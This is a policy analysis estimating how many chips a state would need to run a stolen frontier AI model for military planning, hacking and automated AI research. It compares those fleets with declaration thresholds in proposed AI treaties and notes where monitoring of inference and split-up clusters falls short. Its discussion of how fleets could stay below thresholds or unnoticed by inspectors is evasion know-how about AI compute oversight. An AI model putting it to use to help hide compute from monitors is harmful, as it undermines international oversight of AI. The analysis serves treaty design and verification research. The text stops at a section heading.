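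AI research is still only partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A state that stole a model today could run many very fast copies of such a system, but it would still need people to decide what they should work on.

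### What OpenAI's researchers use

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, median spending was near zero in February, reached about $150 in June and climbed steeply from late July. His best guess about the steep climb is that researchers had just got access to GPT-6 Astra. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a trend to the same spending.

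For every eight-hour workday of human labour, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of running time. This is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have used about 1,000 continuous agents in August. If running time has doubled every month since, the same laboratory would now use about 12,000. That is probably too high, because spending can also rise when researchers switch to more expensive models.

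The agents still need a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent about 12 times as much as the median, so some people can evidently keep ten or more agents busy. On that basis, a state with 500 good AI researchers could perhaps direct 5,000 agents, but directing 100,000 would require either a much larger staff or a model that needs less supervision.

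### From agents to chips

The earlier example of 10,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second without pause, scales up or down in proportion.

| Continuous agents | Blackwell chips, central | In H100-equivalents, central | In H100-equivalents, high to low throughput | H100s, if used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 | 210 to 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 10,000 | 2,100 to 42,000 | 17,000 |
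| 100,000 | 42,000 | 100,000 | 21,000 to 420,000 | 170,000 |

The central estimate is easy to remember: one agent takes about one H100-equivalent on Blackwell chips, or 1.7 actual H100s.

Prices give a rough check. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer, Steinberger, whose 100 agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 each when optimised. OpenAI's figures imply a higher price. If a tenth of its researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths spend at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day, or about $38 an hour when spread over 25 agent-hours.

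If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, API prices again give an upper limit on the number of chips needed to run each agent. For the AES project, the limit at that rent was about five times the estimate based on tokens, so the last column shows the limit divided by five.

| Agents | API price per agent-hour | Ceiling, in H100s per agent | A fifth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test | $11 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
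| Steinberger's agents | $18 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Steinberger's agents, optimised | $4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's researchers | at least $38 | at least 19 | at least 3.8 |

The estimate of 1.7 H100s falls within this range. The agreement is partly luck, because the factor of five comes from a single project and other companies may have different profit margins.

Other counts of AI workers assume very different models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an American company runs 200,000 copies of its research model in March 2027, shortly after China has stolen the weights of an earlier version. At the central rate here, that many copies would take about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models. Even with 40 million H100-equivalents, twice what chip makers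 had sold by the end of 2025, each would have to run about 50 agents, compared with one at the central rate. A state could run far more agents on a small model, but it wouldn't need to steal a frontier model to do so. The cost of a given level of performance is also falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*.

### How much hardware do experiments take?

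Experiments at the leading laboratories take much more computing power than these agents would. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to serving customers or training the models it released. The Longterm Wiki's summary of the same research puts OpenAI's total compute spending that year at about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference.

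Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result. If five-sevenths of the fleet still went to research, research used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and ten thousand agents would have needed less than 1 percent of that.

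AI laboratories have grown since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the whole quarter, though some of that compute serves customers.

But a laboratory can do useful research with fewer than a million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories have managed with much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, so the two Chinese companies together spent less than $680 million, the price of renting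 about 39,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. They too spent much more on experiments than on final training runs.

MiniMax and Zhipu could learn from larger laboratories' published work, and Anthropic says MiniMax also distilled Claude. Their budgets are therefore a better guide to the cost of staying some months behind the frontier than to the cost of leading it.

### The case that experiments limit progress

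AI software improves mainly because researchers try many ideas and keep the few that work. More researchers produce more ideas, but testing each idea requires chips, so beyond some point extra researchers only lengthen the wait for them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$v = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

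Here $v$ is the speed of software progress, $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the compute available for research. If all three equal 1 for a leading laboratory today, ten times the labour with the same compute gives 3.5 times the speed, and a hundred times the labour gives about 13 times.

Evidence from Anthropic is consistent with this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data in October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026), and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

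Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, each chip becomes more useful to them, so a sensible company will also double its research compute. His model attributes 55 percent of the combined effect to AI and 45 percent to the extra compute, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to 44 percent. The calculation assumes that chips don't get more expensive as the company buys more. If extra chips become scarce and expensive, the company will buy fewer and AI's share will be larger.

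One Anthropic researcher told METR that their work was now limited only by ideas and compute, not by coding. METR nevertheless expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to assign more compute to research. A state trying to keep its fleet small or hidden would not have that option.

The model may even be too kind to a state with few chips, because it lets labour replace compute without limit. A more general formula that economists use adds a number $\rho$, which sets how easily one input can replace the other:

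$$v = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

As $\rho$ approaches zero, this becomes Tadepalli's version. If $\rho$ is negative, speed cannot exceed $0.45^{1/\rho} \times C$, however many researchers there are. The table applies this to a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, about 1/120 of the amount estimated for OpenAI.

| $\rho$ | Highest speed with a full laboratory's compute | Highest speed with 1/120 of it |
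|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit, but matching the laboratory takes 50 times its labour |
| −0.2 | 54 times today's | 45 percent of today's |
| −0.5 | 4.9 times today's | 4 percent of today's |
| −1 | 2.2 times today's | 2 percent of today's |

A year's worth of progress at today's speed would take 25 years at 4 percent of that speed and just over two years at 45 percent. Much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks is about the value of $\rho$, and there is little evidence on which value fits AI research.

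### The case that better experiments relax the limit

People who expect faster progress reply that the number of chips doesn't set a fixed limit on research, because researchers can get more out of each one. Choosing the right experiment saves the compute that ten wrong ones would use. A researcher can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, or stop a run that is clearly failing. Each gain in training efficiency also reduces the compute that later experiments need, so the same fleet can run more of them.

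In work published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Davidson and Eth examined how far this could go. They describe a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software fast enough to sustain rapid progress on the same hardware. This would be especially worrying under a treaty that counts chips.

The size of the fleet depends heavily on research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes *AI 2027*, which expected "sharply diminishing returns" from limited hardware unless AI also became better at choosing experiments. Better taste reduces the number of experiments the project has to run, while faster coding only gets each one started sooner.

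### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, which always used Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of the chip's time.

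Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Only about three experts tried each task, so the bar was lower than if all 24 had tried every task.

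The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models are getting much faster at reaching a good answer. The quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

In Tadepalli's model, getting 2.3 times as much out of the same compute would speed up progress by about 45 percent. This would be a large gain for a state whose researchers had previously worked without AI, but it would give the state no advantage over the laboratory that trained the stolen model, which also uses it and has far more chips. If development continued elsewhere at the recent rate, the stolen model would have only a quarter of the newest model's experimental efficiency after six months. The stolen model would keep its value for longer under a treaty that stopped development elsewhere.

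Real research is harder than these tasks. Every TasteVal task came with a clear score that took less than ten minutes to compute, while researchers at a laboratory often have to decide how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, whereas the best human experts did so at the start.

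Among 540 of the models' submissions, most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a fundamentally new component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of novelty may reflect the short tasks as much as the models' limits.

TasteVal also tested whether extra inference can save on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, often until it had written 200,000 tokens. It then used its experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. If the effect is real, a state could replace some of its experiments with thinking, but at a higher total cost.

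A model that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run the experiment. On 1,173 past experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate of improvement, they would close 90 percent of that gap around October 2030.

When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in large parallel experiments as it does on one H100.

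### A range for the whole project

TasteVal also gives a low estimate of how much experimental hardware each agent needs. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, about $100 for the H100 and the rest for tokens. By the same conversion as before, producing those tokens would have taken about 18 H100-hours, while the experiments used 40. The experiments therefore needed roughly two chips for every chip running the agents.

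OpenAI had more than 100 times as many research chips as it would have needed to run 10,000 agents. That ratio overstates what a project would require, because OpenAI was already renting those chips before its agents were very useful, and it used some of them to train full-sized models. A ratio of ten to one is a guess at what a project would require. The table uses the central inference estimates.

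| Continuous agents | Inference alone, in H100-equivalents | With small experiments (2 to 1) | With larger experiments (10 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.1 million |

A project with 1,000 to 10,000 agents would therefore need about 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 3,000 to 110,000 in all. The lower end is about the size of the fleet for 1,000 break-ins a day, with some room for failures. The middle row, with small experiments, is close to what MiniMax and Zhipu together could have rented in 2025, so it is a plausible size for a serious national project.

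Running 100,000 agents would make sense only for a state that already had a laboratory on the scale of xAI's or OpenAI's. With fewer chips, most of the agents would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

### Research under a training cap

A cap on the size of each training run would not restrict most experiments. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion operations per second in training, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, takes 6,900 hours to reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ operations. A full TasteVal attempt uses about 170 times less compute than that threshold. With 10,000 H100s, a state could complete about 35 experiments a day, each just below the threshold.

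Tadepalli argues that his results favour limits on total research compute, which would be harder to avoid by splitting the work into small runs. But it would be difficult to tell chips used for research from chips that serve users, since the same hardware can do both.

Small experiments can still mislead because some innovations, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, help more as training runs get larger, according to Epoch AI. A project that could only test small models might discard its best idea, or keep one that stops working at scale. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. That helps researchers extrapolate from small models, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later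 stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Some useful work needs no large run. The agents could improve the software that serves the stolen model, for example by reproducing optimisations the thief failed to steal, and measure the gain within minutes. Doubling the throughput would halve the fleet needed for every other use.

They could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At the central rate, 100 Blackwell chips would generate that many in four days. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on them would need about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, well below the monitoring threshold. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled version needs about a twentieth of R1's memory. It scored 62 percent on GPQA, a test of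 graduate-level science, compared with 72 percent for R1. Distilled models often do worse on tasks unlike the tests their makers had in mind, but one like this might be good enough for routine staff work.

Retraining the stolen model itself would take more compute. If it uses 150 billion parameters per token, the draft's limit of $10^{23}$ operations for further training would allow about 110 billion tokens. That is slightly more than the 100 billion tokens of Claude's output that MiniMax may have obtained, which Epoch AI thinks could meaningfully improve a model. A state could therefore adapt the stolen model to its own weapons, languages or networks without breaking the limit. Building a clearly stronger general model would probably take much more training.

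A cap may also shift chips to work it still allows. In August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra in the affected training work fell by 59 percent, but increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A state under a training cap would probably move its spare chips to inference and small experiments in the same way.

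The results of such research could matter most if the treaty collapsed or the state decided to break it. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 10,000 H100s would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 290 days, and 100,000 would do so in 29 days. If the agents had meanwhile made training three times as efficient, the smaller fleet would need a little over three months.

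## Would the fleet fall below treaty declaration thresholds?

The proposed declaration thresholds range from 16 H100-equivalents to about 100,000, and almost all the fleets estimated so far fall in between. Whether a state would have to declare its fleet therefore depends mostly on which threshold a treaty adopts. At the lowest threshold, it also depends on the size of the stolen model and whether the chips are all in one place.

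### What each threshold was meant to catch

The highest threshold was briefly law in the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power to the government. It applied to clusters in a single data centre that could perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The order didn't specify a precision, and at 8 bits about 50,000 would have reached the threshold.

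The order also required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at half its peak speed, would finish such a run in 23 days, so the cluster threshold was a reasonable way to identify who could train a frontier model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the training threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is still in force, assumes someone can reliably measure or report the compute. A state that stole a trained model would have no training compute of its own to report.

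Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed limits that apply directly to inference. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls for a hard cap of $10^{20}$ operations per second on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs. Developers would also have to report any model that runs faster than $10^{18}$ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. The limits are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines the rate as all the computation that could have affected an output, divided by the time since the previous output.

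This cap would hardly affect a thief. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second with 150 billion active parameters performs about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. If 10,000 such agents all contributed to one result, their writing would take $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, less than a sixth of the reporting threshold. The proposal also allows a simpler approximation, the full speed of the cluster that runs the model. By that measure, a fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared, but it would reach only a tenth of the cap.

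*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Only three limit hardware speed. Two of these are Aguirre's and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a threshold of 16 H100s. The third, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above $10^{17}$ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and prohibit anything above $10^{19}$ (about 10,000 H100s). A fourth proposal limits only the total computation in a training run, and the other four set no number. In one of those four, Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

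MIRI's threshold is by far the lowest. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the threshold is meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household and personal use. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so 16 H100s equal roughly 50 to 160 PCs.

### The fleets beside the thresholds

The table uses the central estimates for a 5-trillion-parameter model on Blackwell chips and assumes that each fleet is at a single site. The thresholds are in H100-equivalents.

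| Fleet | H100-equivalents | MIRI draft: 16 | *A Narrow Path*, licence: 100 | Aguirre, reporting: 1,000 | *A Narrow Path*, ban: 10,000 | Executive order and Aguirre's cap: 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military: planning cell of 20 | 23 | above | below | below | below | below |
| Military: theatre headquarters | 230 | above | above | below | below | below |
| Military: 50,000 users | 1,200 | above | above | above | below | below |
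| Military: whole force, 500,000 users | 12,000 | above | above | above | above | below |
| Cyber: up to 30 break-in attempts a day | 23 | above | below | below | below | below |
| Cyber: 1,000 attempts a day | 670 | above | above | below | below | below |
| Cyber: 10,000 attempts a day | 6,700 | above | above | above | below | below |
| Research: 1,000 agents, small experiments | 3,000 | above | above | above | below | below |
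| Research: 10,000 agents, small experiments | 30,000 | above | above | above | above | below |
| Research: 10,000 agents, larger experiments | 110,000 | above | above | above | above | above |

Only the largest research project exceeds the old American threshold, so a treaty with the same threshold would let a state run a serious hacking campaign and give its whole army access to the stolen model without declaring anything.

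Some of these results could easily change, because throughput could be five times higher or four times lower than the central value. The fleet for 1,000 break-in attempts a day might need as few as 130 H100-equivalents or as many as 2,700, so it could fall on either side of Aguirre's reporting threshold. The results in the MIRI column are much less sensitive to throughput. Even at the highest throughput, the theatre headquarters would need 19 Blackwell chips, or about 48 H100-equivalents, which is three times MIRI's threshold.

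Of the three uses, research would be the hardest to run on a small fleet. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued the hardware that developers used to create new AI techniques. If past growth continues, the median for a single technique will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and researchers would want to test many techniques.

The two fleets of 23 H100-equivalents are much closer to MIRI's threshold. Each runs a single copy of the model on nine chips, and a fleet running a smaller model could fall below the threshold.

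### What counts as a covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines a covered chip cluster as a group of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or accelerator memory. The limits are 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1,280 GB. A state would not have to declare exactly 16 H100s, because they reach both limits without exceeding them.

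Under the definition, chips also belong to the same group if they are physically in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if a network joins them to perform workloads together. Three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. A single Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips is also a covered cluster.

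The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links that AI developers use for training. Ordinary people would therefore not create a covered cluster by accident.

Article V gives a state 120 days from the agreement taking effect to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval, except in an emergency. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. A state that kept a fleet of 230 H100-equivalents off the register would violate the agreement no matter what the chips were doing.

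However, the agreement would not prohibit running the stolen model. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that such a regime permits inference on existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run it. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful one, so a stolen model that is good at AI research might qualify.

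Koopmanschap and Barten describe a compute threshold as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Large-scale training has a threshold the size of a big cluster, but the threshold for running a stolen model is only the compute needed to run one copy. For a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that could be as little as 8 H100-equivalents.

### The memory limit

The original 2025 definition counted only computing capacity. MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 to make distributed training harder. In distributed training, many small groups of chips at different sites each process part of the training data and regularly combine their results. The original definition already forbade this, because the groups would work together over a network, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't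 necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small group, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger operation.

The MIRI researcher who proposed the change built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs larger than anyone has tried. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and increases the number of sites needed fivefold. The accuracy of these figures depends on the extrapolation, and MIRI published them in a summary before releasing the full report.

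The post does not discuss inference, but the limit has a large effect on it. At 4 bits, the largest model that fits is

$$\frac{1{,}280 \text{ GB}}{0.5 \text{ bytes}} = 2.56 \text{ trillion parameters}$$

This leaves no room for the key-value cache or for weights kept at higher precision. At 8 bits the maximum is 1.28 trillion.

Under the original definition, the maximum depended on the chip, because sixteen H100-equivalents of newer chips, which have more memory relative to their speed, could hold a much larger model than sixteen H100s could. The table uses the manufacturers' memory figures, which are 141 GB for the H200 and 144 GB for Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

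| Chip | Most chips, capacity limit only | Largest 4-bit model | Most chips, both limits | Largest 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 2.6 trillion | 16 | 2.6 trillion |
| H200 | 16 | 4.5 trillion | 9 | 2.5 trillion |
| GB300 | 6 | 3.5 trillion | 4 | 2.3 trillion |
| Ascend 950DT | 32 | 9.2 trillion | 8 | 2.3 trillion |

The amendment therefore matters most for the chips that China makes. Before the amendment, an undeclared group of Ascend chips could have held almost any model a frontier developer is likely to have built. Now such a group can hold a model of at most about 2.5 trillion parameters, whichever type of Ascend chip it uses.

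On 16 H100s, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits would leave 480 GB for its cache, which is plenty because the model's design keeps the cache small. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would just fit on the H100s but not on four GB300s. A 5-trillion-parameter model needs 2,500 GB for its weights alone, almost twice the memory of 16 H100s, so no undeclared group of chips could run it at a useful speed.

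Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and notes that the weights of the top open models total around 1 TB. A model of that size would fit on such a cluster. Whether the closed models would fit depends on their size, which is disputed. Claude Opus 4.6 would fit at 4 bits if it has 1.6 trillion parameters, as Li's revised estimate suggests, but that estimate's upper bound of 5.1 trillion is about twice the most that would fit. GPT-5.5 would fit if Li's critics are right about its size, but not if Li is. This dispute hardly mattered for a large fleet, but here it determines whether the thief must declare anything.

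An undeclared group of chips large enough to hold the model would still have limited uses. In vLLM's test, 12 GB300s served 256 agents with V4 Pro. Four would serve perhaps a few dozen, less than a third as many, because smaller batches waste capacity. That is enough for a planning cell or a steady series of break-in attempts, but far too few for a theatre headquarters at its busiest.

### Why a limit per site binds inference less

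During training, all the chips update the same weights, so they must keep exchanging their updates. For a 5-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, one full update is 10,000 GB, which would take 53 minutes to send over a 25 Gbit/s connection. If a training run needed 10,000 such exchanges, sending the data alone would take about a year. Researchers have found ways to exchange less data less often, and Barnett notes that frontier AI companies still publish such work, but training across sites remains slower and more difficult than training in one place.

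Memory is also a tighter limit for training than for inference. A common training method stores the weights, the proposed changes to them and some running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. With 1,280 GB, a single group could train a model of about 80 billion parameters. For inference at 4 bits per parameter, the same memory holds a model 32 times larger.

Copies of a model can answer different questions without communicating with each other, and the only data that has to go in and out is text. At about four bytes per token, the output of 10,000 agents each writing 50 tokens per second comes to 16 Mbit/s, which a home internet connection can carry. If they also received 25 input tokens for every output token, the total would be about 400 Mbit/s, or a sixtieth of the draft's limit.

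Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the data flowing in and out of a group of chips relies on this difference. Their example is a group of 128 chips, which would have 10,240 GB of memory if the chips were H100s. That is enough to hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, so the restriction would do little to stop a thief from running one.

A limit on the size of each site is therefore a weaker restriction on inference than on training. The MIRI agreement partly addresses this with rules that apply across sites. One is the clause on chips that perform workloads together. Article V also lets a state keep small groups of chips undeclared only if it doesn't combine them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. It forbids a state to break up, conceal or reassign chips so that they no longer meet the definition. States must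 also make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters as they form.

Under these clauses, a state clearly could not legally avoid declaring a large fleet by breaking it up. The clauses are less clear about chips that were never in one place. Agents that share a project and pass results to one another are plainly performing a workload together, but two copies that serve unrelated offices may not be. A treaty could settle this by counting all the chips under one government's control. The draft could already mean this, since it applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", but then its permission to keep small groups undeclared would make little sense.

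The clauses are harder to enforce than to write. MIRI expects whistleblowers and surprise inspections to expose a distributed training operation, partly because inspectors at one site might find evidence linking it to the others. Copies of a model that work independently would leave less such evidence. The memory limit is more useful here because it applies to each group separately. If the stolen model is too large for any undeclared group, inspectors don't have to show that several groups belong together.

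### Is 16 too low?

Critics of the draft say a limit of 16 H100s is much too strict. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to perform $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the size of the largest training runs in 2025. Those runs didn't cause a catastrophe, so the critics argue that a limit of about 64 H100s would still be safe even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

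The drafters answer that they want to stop runs much smaller than that. The agreement prohibits training above $10^{24}$ operations, a five-hundredth of that size. Chips can also train about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak would reach the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, so a run of that size is feasible on undeclared chips. Reaching the prohibited level would take them two years, which is impractical, but 64 H100s could do it in six months.

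Cost was another reason for choosing 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The drafters also thought smaller groups of chips would be too difficult to find, and expected even groups of 16 to be a challenge.

These reasons concern training and practicality, but the choice of threshold would affect inference at least as much. If the threshold were 64 H100s and the memory limit rose in proportion, an undeclared group could have 5,120 GB, enough for a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits or a 5-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Almost any plausible frontier model would then fit. The drafters mention that the threshold might instead have to fall to 8 H100s. An undeclared group would then have at most 640 GB, which could hold 1.28 trillion parameters at 4 bits, too few even for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

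The draft's notes also describe a gradual approach, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days. The first stage would cover only the largest research project in the table. The second would add the 10,000-agent project with small experiments and the whole-force military fleet. Only later stages would cover the hacking fleets. According to the notes, though, declaring sites in stages could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

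After a theft became known, the head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change, so a lower threshold would probably not last if one of them were the thief.

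## Could the stolen model run on declared chips?

A state might be able to run the stolen model on chips it has declared and opened to inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, permits inference on existing models, and its chip rules don't address where a model's weights came from. Article VIII restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, presumably even when a model does the research, but it doesn't cover military planning or hacking.

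### What Article VII checks

Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site checks of how they use their declared chips. The treaty's technical body chooses the methods, which can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, the operator's own account of its workloads, and re-runs of those workloads. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance that a site is complying, the site must switch its chips off.

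Monitoring of declared chips is mainly meant to rule out large-scale training. Evidence that a chip isn't training does little to identify which model it is running, because a stolen model and a permitted one of similar design do much the same arithmetic. It does even less to identify who is using the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the same search for software flaws can be legitimate when a defender runs it and misuse when an attacker does.

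The drafters acknowledge that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They could accept this gap partly because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is harder to rely on now that METR has found that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research.

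Work on sensors also concentrates on training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 to look for training hidden among declared inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has the same target. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that Hausenloy and Li built a prototype in which Claude read data on power, memory and temperature and classified the size of the model as well as the type of work. If a site had declared a small model and the readings suggested a very large one, inspectors would have a reason to look more closely.

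### The fleet as a share of declared capacity

No state has declared its chips under such a treaty, so we have to assume how many a state would have. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. A state with a tenth of them would have 1.5 million, somewhat less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a state with a hundredth would have 150,000. Since the draft treaty bans large training runs, most of that capacity would be free for inference.

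| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Share of 1.5 million | Share of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy: planning cell, or up to 30 break-in attempts a day | 23 | 0.0015% | 0.015% |
| Theatre headquarters | 230 | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 break-in attempts a day | 670 | 0.045% | 0.45% |
| Whole force, 500,000 users | 12,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10,000 research agents, inference only | 10,000 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 10,000 research agents, small experiments | 30,000 | 2% | 20% |

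In the larger state, the hacking fleet would use less than 0.05 percent of the declared capacity. Even the whole-force fleet would use less than 1 percent, and a verifier looking at total use couldn't distinguish that from ordinary changes in demand. In the smaller state, the research project would use a fifth of all the chips, and other users would probably notice the shortage.

### Why bandwidth limits don't help

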